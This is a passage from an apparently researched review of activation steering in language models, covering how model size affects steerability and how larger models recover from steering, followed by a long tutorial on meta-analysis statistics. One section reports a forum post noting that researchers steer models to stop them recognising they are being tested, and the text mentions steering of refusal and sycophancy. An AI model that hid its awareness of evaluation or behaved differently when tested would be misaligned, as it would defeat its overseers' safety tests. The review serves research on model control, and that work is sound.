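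*Steering off Course* reports that function vectors for translating from English into another language worked poorly in many models, which is the paper's closest result to one about a trait. If other methods failed on the same task, the task would be a likely cause. Further training had no consistent effect. Compared with base models, models that had further training did better when function vectors were used but worse when task vectors were used, so Macocco and colleagues' finding about instruction tuning can't be a general rule.

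### Larger models

Most studies of steering use open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the evidence on larger ones conflicts. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. The effect shrank with size, and they fitted a curve to its peak y for a model with x billion parameters:

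y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and level off, so the good fit doesn't establish a scaling law. The experiment also covers only one trait.

The apparent effect of model size on steering can depend on the unit of steering strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) steered 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. It measured how much the log-probability of the concept's words rose relative to that of words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. With a fixed layer and an unscaled vector, the probability of the concept's words rose more in larger Qwen3 models, the opposite of Ali and colleagues' trend. But the vector's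 length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so some models were steered more strongly than others.

Wu, Zhao and Chen then set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength using concepts left out of the final test. The effect now rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so the total change from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could be anything from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3. The effect was also significant in all five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, ranging from 4.5 to 22.9. This is good evidence that the effect does not collapse as models grow, at least when it is measured by the probabilities of a concept's words. It doesn't show what happens to traits in free text.

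Other results point in both directions:

- Billa found that the average rise in the target word's probability more than tripled between Pythia models of 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but levelled off after 2.8 billion.
- Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in Qwen3, while prompting became more effective.
- *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness did not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters, because larger models more often declined to comment. Adding worked examples to the prompt restored the gains in models of up to 65 billion.
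- In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

These studies differ in trait, method, unit of strength and scoring, so they don't establish whether larger models are harder to steer.

### Models that resist steering

Larger models might also detect and correct a problem, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did when McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic. It explicitly started again in 7.4% of its replies to ordinary how-to questions, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. The four smaller models they tested restarted in at most 1.2% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

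Off-topic text alone can prompt the model to restart its reply, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

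It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. While the vector was still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may give the model clearer context, or the model may partly counteract the vector.

Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track raised its rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such recovery matters mainly when steering conflicts with the user's request. A formal tone or a cheerful mood gives the model nothing to correct, so resistance could make some traits harder to steer than others. Model size may not be the cause of this resistance, because the five models also differ in family and training.

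McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts. They tried a broader judge that also counted gradual recovery, but it gave its highest-scoring replies an average of 8.2, while people gave the same replies 3.3. Selecting the replies the judge scored highest exaggerates the gap, but they were still right not to rely on the judge.

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that models' resistance will eventually make single-vector steering ineffective. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the text stays coherent. The post predicts that this range will narrow as models improve, until no strength works. This would matter for safety tests, because researchers use steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

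The post includes a small experiment in which Gemma 3 models were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. A vector built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" could push smaller models into answering "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent first. Two further questions, about geography and planets, gave a similar pattern in the three smaller models.

Commenters objected that the post had tested only the simplest kind of steering. One suggested that better vectors might still work on larger models, and another reported that a method based on the model's weights showed no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods might work, but said safety would then depend on continually finding them. The author also thought a specific false fact might be unusually hard to induce, perhaps because larger models recall facts through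 more layers and with more redundancy.

That last explanation fits the other evidence well. A larger model probably favours the correct answer, that a caracara is a falcon, more strongly, so the vector has more to overcome. Wu, Zhao and Chen used neutral prompts, which had no correct answer to compete with the vector, and found no decline. Larger models may therefore be harder to steer towards false statements about facts they have learned, but no harder to steer towards a new topic or style. Testing several kinds of trait at every model size, with the strength tuned for each, would settle this.

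Very little published evidence is about frontier models, the most capable ones available. None of the steering experiments described so far used a model with more than 72 billion parameters. Steering requires access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but one demonstration can't show which traits are easy or hard to steer.

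### How each choice shifts the results

| Choice | Effect on how steerable a trait appears |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice instead of free text | Higher for corrigibility, lower for some emotion vectors |
| One sampled reply instead of probabilities | Can hide a real shift |
| Stricter threshold for fluency and relevance | Lower, especially with strong steering |
| Leaving out traits that fail the threshold | Higher on average |
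| Percentage increase over the unsteered score | Higher for traits that start low |
| Perplexity as the only check on quality | Higher when steering causes repetition |
| Scoring rules that reward dominant expression | Higher for exaggerated replies |
| Instruction-tuned instead of base model | Lower for added concepts; for task performance, higher with function vectors and lower with task vectors |
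| Testing a method on new model families | Often lower |
| One fixed layer and strength | Usually lower, and can create a false trend with model size |
| Larger model | Lower for false answers to known facts; mixed for other targets |

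## Reviews that count successes and failures across papers

Pooling many papers could average out some of these distortions, if the papers aren't all biased in the same direction. No one seems to have published a formal meta-analysis of steering, prompting or ablation by trait, which would put every result on a common scale and give more weight to the more precise ones.

Some related reviews address other questions. Long, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, call their review of more than 150 prompting papers a meta-analysis, but they classify properties of prompts rather than the traits the prompts target. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, ran a formal meta-analysis, but used it to compare how well language models and humans persuade people. *Same Signal, Different Semantics*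 (2026) applies similar statistics to 126 configurations of software-writing agents, all within one paper. For traits, the closest substitute is the survey by Wehner and colleagues, who counted how many papers succeeded and how many failed.

### Successes and failures by kind of trait

Wehner and colleagues started from three early papers, looked for later work that cited them, searched for terms such as "activation steering" and followed up references. They included a paper if it identified how a trained language model represents a concept and then changed the model's internal representations to control its behaviour. This covers some methods that train or edit weights, so the survey is broader than steering in the sense used here. The search was exhaustive only for papers published by 31 August 2024. For each paper, they recorded which concepts its authors had steered successfully and which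 they had not:

| Kind of trait | Successes | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level behaviour, such as honesty | 56 | 8 | 13% |
| Tasks, such as classification | 11 | 4 | 27% |
| Language and style | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Knowledge and beliefs | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Content, such as a topic | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Values and goals | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| Grammatical features | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 107 | 14 | 12% |

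The counts are too uncertain to rank the kinds of trait. Only tasks stand out, with a failure rate of 27% compared with 9% for everything else. If the entries are independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That figure understates the role of chance, because tasks were singled out for having the highest failure rate of the seven kinds. The rows without failures are also inconclusive. For language and style, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 31%, which includes the rate for tasks.

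These reviews also can't be used to test most of the theories, because their categories are too broad. More than half of the entries are grouped under "high-level behaviour", regardless of the trait's vocabulary, its starting level or the consistency of its direction.

For the most common traits, Wehner and colleagues define success as a significant improvement over the unsteered model, which is a low bar. The table lists no failures for content, yet mean-difference vectors did far worse than prompting on AXBENCH's topics. If the same definition applies to content, a vector can count as a success and still control a topic badly.

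A separate count covers the seven traits that papers had controlled most often. Truthfulness has 17 successes and refusal has ten, with one failure each. Harmfulness, toxicity, fairness, sentiment and privacy have 56 successes in total and no failures. Sycophancy is missing, although the survey names three papers that controlled it and two that couldn't. The cut-off was five papers, so sycophancy should qualify unless only successes count, in which case the list was bound to favour traits that respond well.

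A yes-or-no record also leaves out much of what was found about sycophancy. One of the three papers counted as successes is by Panickssery and colleagues, whose sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy in one of the tests.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wehner and colleagues also looked at papers that compared steering with prompting, and counted which method controlled the target better. In their table, steering did better in 18 papers and worse in 7, a success rate of 72% across 25 papers. Their text gives 75% across 24 papers, which would mean steering did better in 18 and worse in 6.

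The survey's list of the papers behind the count doesn't show which is right. It has 20 entries, one of them a duplicate, and omits at least three papers that the survey elsewhere describes as finding prompting better, including AXBENCH. The mismatch hardly changes the result, because the 95% interval for 18 out of 25 is already wide, from 52% to 86%.

Two other problems matter more. First, most of the comparisons come from papers that propose or promote a steering method, and Wehner and colleagues warn that this favours steering. Researchers with a new method have good reason to tune it carefully and much less reason to look for the best prompt. Second, Wehner and colleagues averaged the results whenever a paper tested several tasks. A paper in which steering won on personality and lost on public figures would therefore count as one win or one loss, which would hide the difference between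 traits.

### Why counting votes misleads

Statisticians call this way of pooling results vote counting. Its main fault is that whether a study counts as a success or a failure depends on its sample size as well as on the effect.

Suppose that steering raises the share of replies showing a trait from 40% to 50%, and that ten teams each compare 100 steered replies with 100 unsteered ones. The standard error of each team's result is about 7 percentage points, so an increase has to reach about 14 points to be significant. The teams measure these increases:

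2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 19 points

All ten teams find an increase, but only three of the ten increases are statistically significant. A vote count gives three successes and seven failures, and a reader would conclude that steering usually fails for this trait. But the average increase is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14, which is strong evidence that steering works.

More studies of the same size wouldn't help. Each would have only about a 30% chance of reaching significance, so a hundred of them would produce about 70 failures and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 replies per condition, almost every study would succeed. Two traits that respond equally well can therefore have very different records of success if researchers tested one of them on more replies. Sample sizes vary this much, from Jalal-Kamali's 50 test prompts for clarifying questions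 to Bas and Novak's 1,000 for each trait.

Vote counting can also overstate small effects. If steering raises a trait by 1.5 points with 10,000 replies per condition, the increase is statistically significant, so it counts as a success just as a 50-point increase would.

Selective publication makes the record worse. Suppose a hundred teams run the small study above, and journals publish all 30 significant results but only one in ten of the others. The literature would contain 30 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 81%. The significant results would also show an average increase of about 18 points, nearly twice the true effect, because only teams that overestimated the effect could reach significance. Corrections for publication bias need each study's effect and standard error, which a vote count leaves out.

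### Failures that may not reach print

The survey's low failure rate of 12% is probably partly due to such selection. Of the 87 papers for which Wehner and colleagues collected publication statistics, 60 mainly aimed to improve a method, 22 to apply one and only 3 to evaluate one. A new method that doesn't work is hard to publish, and they warn that failures are less likely to appear. If half of all attempts had failed, the survey's totals would mean that researchers published only 13% of their failures.

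Studies that choose their traits in advance and report all of them usually find more failures. In the 67-trait study by Ong and colleagues, steering failed for 22% to 30% of behaviours, depending on the model. On the six least steerable datasets in the study by Braun and colleagues, the average effect was negative with some kinds of prompt. A literature of published successes would probably not include such datasets.

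*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) steers three models towards personas, named entities, nonsense and refusal. Average success ranged from 20% to 48%, depending on which text supplied the activations for the vector and how the researchers read them. The rates were this low even with the best combination of layers and strength in each case. They are scores averaged over questions and targets, so they can't be compared directly with the survey's 12%, but they suggest that a published success may depend on having found a good way to build the vector.

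Some studies of this kind find few failures, however. All 20 of Robertson and colleagues' traits responded in Gemma 3 27B after tuning. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, only 1 of the 29 traits with room to rise was intractable in Qwen3 8B, compared with 6 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b. Authors who present a single trait may tune it more carefully than anyone can tune 67, so unpublished failures explain only some of the gap. Finding out how much would require a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, which the field does not have.

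### A more successful review of prompting

Pooling papers has worked better for the related question of when chain-of-thought prompting helps. This means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) showed that it helped mainly with mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks, although many researchers had expected it to help with almost any kind of reasoning.

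The review started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. Reading these turned up 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper tried several prompts, the review used the best one for each method, so that a weak prompt for one would not make the other look better.

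A paper qualified whether or not the comparison was its main subject. This probably reduced publication bias, because authors have less reason to hide a disappointing result when their paper doesn't depend on it.

Sprague and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 categories, such as mathematics, commonsense reasoning and text classification. They used descriptions of the tasks and ignored how well models had performed, so they couldn't adjust the categories to fit the results. They also recorded the size of each difference instead of counting it as a vote. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. In a vote count, this 0.7-point gain could have counted the same as a 14-point gain.

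Sprague and colleagues treated the exceptions less rigorously. After seeing the results, they examined the ten largest gains outside the three categories and argued that several involved hidden symbolic reasoning. For example, one spatial task depends on counting steps. This is plausible, but almost any task can look a little symbolic to someone trying to explain why it improved. Even so, a few exceptions, including a set of dialogue ratings, didn't fit this explanation.

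New experiments provided a stronger check. Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets, with these average accuracies:

| Kind of reasoning | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain | Gain as a share of the distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 4% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
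| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 20% |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 36% |

Mathematical tasks had the most room to improve, but the last column shows that this doesn't explain the pattern. Accuracy on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose in all 14 models, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them.

Knowledge looks like an exception, with almost as large a share as symbolic tasks. Much of its gain came from MMLU, a broad exam that includes mathematics. Sprague and colleagues found that up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. The test is a little circular, because a model that reasons through a problem is more likely to write an equals sign. Still, it supports the claim that the gain came from calculation rather than better recall.

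To test why the pattern exists, they also had models write a formal plan for mathematics and logic problems, then either answer at once or work through the plan step by step. Most of the improvement came from carrying out the steps rather than from writing the plan. Passing the plan to a conventional program usually worked better still. Unlike a list of categories, this explanation also predicts which tasks should benefit among those nobody has classified yet.

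### Whether the pattern has lasted

Kurtulush (2026) preregistered and tested a similar prediction in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, although some results for one model were already known. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and a science exam. On programming, the effect ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 23. The experiment confirms the pattern for three models from 2024 without built-in reasoning, but doesn't show that it applies to newer models.

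Newer models often reason without being told to, so their direct answers are a poor baseline. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models never to show their working. About a third of the answers were still too long to be a bare result, and many long answers in the main experiment contained reasoning. Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced a direct answer by writing its opening for the model and stopping the reply after 16 more tokens.

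For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, the measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on the baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the answers the model gave when asked for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over the forced answers. The model was already reasoning in most of its supposedly direct answers, so the first comparison alone could wrongly suggest that written reasoning no longer helps with mathematics. The forced answer isn't a perfect baseline either, because starting a reply and cutting it short can disrupt the model in other ways.

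Sprague and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In their own experiments, they checked that the direct replies gave the answer early. For the 1,218 published comparisons, they relied on the papers' result tables, so some of those gains may be underestimates.

The evidence that written reasoning helps most with calculation and logic has therefore held up fairly well, but telling a model to reason is now much less useful. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that the instruction may even interfere with models trained to reason in their own way. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers, according to Ariel and colleagues. A review of traits would have the same problem whenever newer models already show a trait without intervention.

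## How meta-analysis measures and explains variation

Unlike a vote count, a meta-analysis uses the size and precision of each result to estimate the average effect and how much the true effects differ. It can then test whether a moderator, such as the kind of trait, accounts for the differences. Most of the methods come from medicine. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe the usual ones in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, which is a guide for people who review clinical trials.

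In an invented example, six teams each steer a model towards a different trait and compare about 50 steered replies with 50 unsteered ones. The effect size is the difference between the two average trait scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so an effect of 1.0 is a rise of one standard deviation. Each result has a standard error of 0.2 and therefore a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. Three of the traits are dispositions and three depend on knowledge, in Bas and Novak's sense.

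| Study | Kind of trait | Effect | Distance from the average (0.6) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disposition | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| B | Disposition | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | Disposition | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | Knowledge | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| E | Knowledge | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| F | Knowledge | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The squared distances add up to 1.12.

### The average effect

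The usual method weights each result by the inverse of its variance, so that precise results count for more:

weight = 1 / variance

average = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

standard error of the average = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Every study in the example has a weight of 1 / 0.04 = 25, so the weighted average equals the unweighted average, 0.6. Its standard error is 1 / √150 = 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.76. A study with four times as many replies would have a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 100, so it would count as much as four of the current studies.

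This is a fixed-effect analysis. Its confidence interval normally rests on the assumption that all six studies estimate the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance, which is hard to believe of six different traits. The random-effects model lets the true effects differ:

observed effect = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true effect, u is how far one study's true effect lies from that average, and e is sampling error. The variance of u is called τ² (tau squared). Analysts usually assume that u follows a normal distribution.

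The random-effects model doesn't require a random sample of traits. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that it is enough for the analyst to expect the true effects to differ but not know in advance which will be larger. A researcher who already expects dispositions to respond better than knowledge doesn't meet this condition, and should include the kind of trait in the model from the start.

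### How much the effects differ

The first statistic, Q, compares the spread of the results with the spread that sampling error would produce:

Q = sum of (effect − average)² / variance

In the example, Q = 1.12 / 0.04 = 28. If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would average 5, its degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus one), and would reach 28 or more only about four times in 100,000.

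A test based on Q shows only whether chance alone could explain the differences. With few or small studies, it often misses real differences, and with very many studies it can detect trivial ones. Deeks and colleagues therefore warn against treating a non-significant Q as evidence that the true effects are equal. They also advise against using the test to choose between a fixed-effect and a random-effects analysis.

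To estimate the amount of variation, DerSimonian and Laird proposed in 1986 to find the value of τ² at which the expected Q equals the observed one:

τ² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / (sum of weights − sum of squared weights / sum of weights)

The denominator here is 150 − 3,750 / 150 = 125, so τ² = 23 / 125 = 0.184. If Q is below its degrees of freedom, the formula gives a negative number and the estimate is set to zero. When the sampling variances are equal, as they are here, subtracting that shared value from the variance of the six effects gives the same answer, 1.12 / 5 − 0.04 = 0.184.

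The square root, τ, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as the effects. Here it is 0.43, which is large compared with the average effect of 0.6 because it means steering works several times better on some traits than on others.

The statistic that papers report most often is I²:

I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q = 23 / 28 = 82%

About 82% of the variation in the observed effects therefore reflects real differences between studies, and the other 18% is sampling error.

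### Why I² is not an amount of variation

Many readers take an I² of 82% to mean that the effects vary a lot. But I² is a proportion, and it depends on how precise the studies are. It can also be written as

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

so it rises when sampling error shrinks, even if the true effects stay the same. If teams studied traits like those in the example but collected different numbers of replies, the expected values would be:

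| Replies per condition | Variance of each result | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 98% |

In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) simulated larger and larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. The estimates of τ² stayed the same on average, while I² rose rapidly to nearly 100%. The problem is worse for language models than for medicine, because collecting a thousand more replies costs far less than recruiting a thousand more patients. A pooled analysis of large steering experiments could have an I² of 98% even if the effect of steering varied too little across traits to matter.

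If all six effects and their standard errors were a tenth as large, I² would still be 82%. But the effects would run from 0 to 0.12, τ would be 0.04, and steering would have almost no effect on any of the traits.

Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide to I² in which 50% to 90% may be substantial heterogeneity and 75% to 100% is considerable heterogeneity. The ranges overlap on purpose, and the example's 82% falls into both. With six studies, that estimate is also very uncertain. A standard method gives a 95% interval for τ² of 0.05 to 1.31, which corresponds to an I² between 54% and 97%.

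### From the average to the next trait

A random-effects analysis adds τ² to the variance of each study:

weight = 1 / (variance + τ²)

Each weight in the example is now 1 / 0.224 = 4.5. The average is still 0.6, but its standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.98.

The larger study mentioned earlier would now have a weight of 1 / 0.194 = 5.2, only about 15% more than the others. Extra replies make the estimate for one trait more precise but add no information about other traits. A random-effects analysis gives small studies relatively more influence than a fixed-effect analysis does, which is a drawback when those studies report inflated effects.

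The interval from 0.22 to 0.98 also treats τ² as known, although it is estimated from only six results. In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) found that the standard method often has the wrong rate of false positives and that the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method does considerably better. Here, that method gives an interval from 0.10 to 1.10.

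Both intervals exclude zero, so steering works on average, but it may not work on the next trait. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and it keeps shrinking as studies accumulate, however much the traits differ. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of results that have the same average and standard error. One consists of eight real trials whose effects hardly differ, and the other of 80 invented studies whose effects differ widely in size and direction.

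To describe what a new study might find, Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval:

average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution and so allows for the uncertainty in τ². Higgins and colleagues use two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. With six studies, that is 4 degrees of freedom and t = 2.78, and the interval is

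0.6 ± 2.78 × √(0.184 + 0.037) = −0.71 to 1.91

A new trait of the same general kind could therefore respond very strongly, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Deeks and colleagues now set the degrees of freedom to the number of studies minus one, which gives an interval of −0.61 to 1.81. The choice of degrees of freedom matters little here, because both intervals include large effects in both directions.

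Real meta-analyses show the same contrast. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. The average difference was 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.53, but the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. Q was 16.7 on 13 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.21, although the paper reports it as 0.02 and significant. The test therefore gives no clear evidence of variation, but the average alone would still make a new study's result look too predictable.

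*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug lowered depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo (95% interval 2.2 to 5.0), and a difference of 2 points is enough to matter to patients. The widest prediction interval ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.9 points.

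Prediction intervals are unreliable with few studies. In simulations, Mátrai and colleagues found that a 95% interval contains about 95% of true effects only on average, and that some methods don't achieve even that. For meta-analyses much like the vortioxetine one, between 20% and 50% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, depending on the method, while others covered far too few. So the interval from −0.71 to 1.91 is good evidence that the average poorly predicts the effect for the next trait, but its exact endpoints are not very reliable.

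### Where the variation comes from

A τ² of 0.184 includes every reason why the studies' true effects differ. Higgins and colleagues split the effect that a study estimates into two parts:

effect in this study = effect without bias + bias of this study

If the unbiased part and the bias are unrelated, τ² is the sum of their variances. For steering, the unbiased part would include real differences between traits and models, and the bias would include errors caused by a lenient judge or a badly built vector. Two collections of studies could have the same τ² even if all the variation came from the traits in one and from the judges in the other. Averaging the studies removes the bias only if overestimates and underestimates cancel, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely.

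To look for moderators, a subgroup analysis divides the studies by some property and compares the groups' average effects. In the example, dispositions average 1.0 and knowledge-dependent traits 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.12. The difference is 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.12.

That difference has to be tested directly. The average for dispositions is significantly above zero and the average for knowledge-dependent traits is not, but this does not by itself show that the two groups differ. The same pattern would have appeared if dispositions had averaged 0.25 instead of 1.0, even though the groups would then have differed by only 0.05.

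Meta-regression does the same job with an equation:

effect = b₀ + b₁x + u + e

In a subgroup analysis, x is 1 if the trait is a disposition and 0 if not, and the fitted coefficients are b₀ = 0.2 and b₁ = 0.8. But x can also be a measured quantity, such as a trait's directional agreement, and the equation can include several moderators. The term u now stands for the real variation that the moderators don't explain, and its variance is the residual τ².

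With the kind of trait in the model, each result differs from its own group's average by 0 or 0.2. The squared distances add up to 0.16, so Q falls from 28 to 0.16 / 0.04 = 4. Six results minus two coefficients leaves 4 degrees of freedom, so Q is exactly what sampling error would produce on average, and the estimated residual τ² is 0. The share of the variation that the moderator explains is

R² = (τ² without the moderator − τ² with it) / τ² without it

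= (0.184 − 0) / 0.184 = 100%

This R² leaves out sampling error, so 100% does not mean that the kind of trait predicts every result exactly. Effects among the dispositions still range from 0.8 to 1.2, but sampling error alone could explain that range.

The estimate of zero for the residual τ² is uncertain because it comes from only six studies. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.29, and the upper end is larger than the 0.184 that the moderator was supposed to explain. If the residual τ² were zero, the prediction interval for a new disposition would run from 0.68 to 1.32, which is much narrower than the interval of −0.71 to 1.91 for a trait of unknown kind. If it were 0.29, the interval for a new disposition would run from −0.76 to 2.76.

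R² is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If study C had found an effect of 0.6 instead of 0.8, a shift of one standard error, R² would be 85%. If study E had also found 0.6 instead of 0.4, R² would be 68%.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Even a precisely estimated R² of 100% would not prove that the kind of trait causes the difference. Suppose the three teams studying dispositions searched 20 steering strengths for each trait, and the three studying knowledge-dependent traits tried only two. The wider search alone could explain the larger effects on dispositions.

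Putting both moderators into the equation doesn't help. Because the same three studies have a disposition and a wide search, the data fix only the sum of the two influences:

| Rise due to being a disposition | Rise due to the wider search | Predicted effect, dispositions | Predicted effect, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

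All four rows give the same predictions, so they have the same Q, residual τ² and R². The two moderators are confounded, so more studies with the same pairing would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it between them.

Deeks and colleagues give a medical example. An analysis of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia might find that they succeed more often when the sibling donor is a certain age. The patient's age probably explains this, because siblings tend to be close in age.

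In principle, one study that breaks the pairing is enough to separate the effect of the kind of trait from that of the search. Suppose study A, with its effect of 1.0, had tried only two strengths. The model would then estimate an effect of 0.8 for the kind of trait and zero for the search. But the 95% intervals would be wide, from 0.35 to 1.25 for the kind of trait and from −0.48 to 0.48 for the search, and the separation would hold only if nothing else about study A were unusual.

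Deeks and colleagues consider differences found within studies more reliable than differences between studies. The experiments on many traits have this advantage.

### False and hidden moderators

With few studies, some property will often match the results by chance. Six studies can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so a property that three of them share but that has nothing to do with steering has a one in ten chance of separating the three largest effects from the three smallest. If a reviewer codes ten such properties that are independent of one another, there is a 65% chance that at least one will separate the effects this way, and that property would have an R² of 100%.

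To guard against this, Deeks and colleagues recommend choosing a few moderators before seeing the results, with a reason for each. They also suggest having at least ten studies for each moderator, and more if the studies are unevenly divided. The invented example has six studies, which by this rule is too few for even one moderator.

A trait's starting level needs special care as a moderator because the effect is calculated from it. Suppose steering raises every trait from 50 to 70, but each team measures the unsteered score with some error. A team that measures 45 will report a gain of 25, and one that measures 55 will report a gain of 15. Traits with low starting levels will then seem to gain more, although all gain the same. Deeks and colleagues describe this problem for trials in which the untreated group's risk is used as a moderator. Special methods can correct for it, and measuring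 the starting level on a separate set of unsteered replies would avoid it.

Meta-regression can also miss a real moderator. If each of ten studies tested an equal mix of dispositions and knowledge-dependent traits and reported only its overall average, the effect would be about 0.6 in every study. A meta-regression would then show no relationship between the mix of traits and the effect, even though dispositions responded five times as strongly as knowledge-dependent traits within every study. Detecting that difference would require separate results for each trait.

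### An R² of 82% from seven papers

These problems combine in the review of persuasion by Hölbling and colleagues, who collected 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven papers. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither side was clearly more persuasive. But I² was 76%, and the reviewers looked for moderators that might explain the variation.

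They tested three factors: the model family (GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude), the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject (health, politics or other). None was significant when tested alone. In a regression with all three, every coefficient was significant and R² was 82%. They suggest that testing one factor at a time may understate its influence, but warn that the combined regression may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance features of these particular studies.

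That warning is worth taking seriously because the model has only 12 results, while the rule of ten requires at least 30 for three moderators. It also has six coefficients for only seven papers, each with its own combination of model family, format and subject. Seven coefficients could fit any seven paper averages exactly. Six can fit them exactly if the gap between "other" subjects and politics is the same for Claude as for GPT-3. So if results within each paper are similar, the model will have a high R² almost regardless of why the papers differ.

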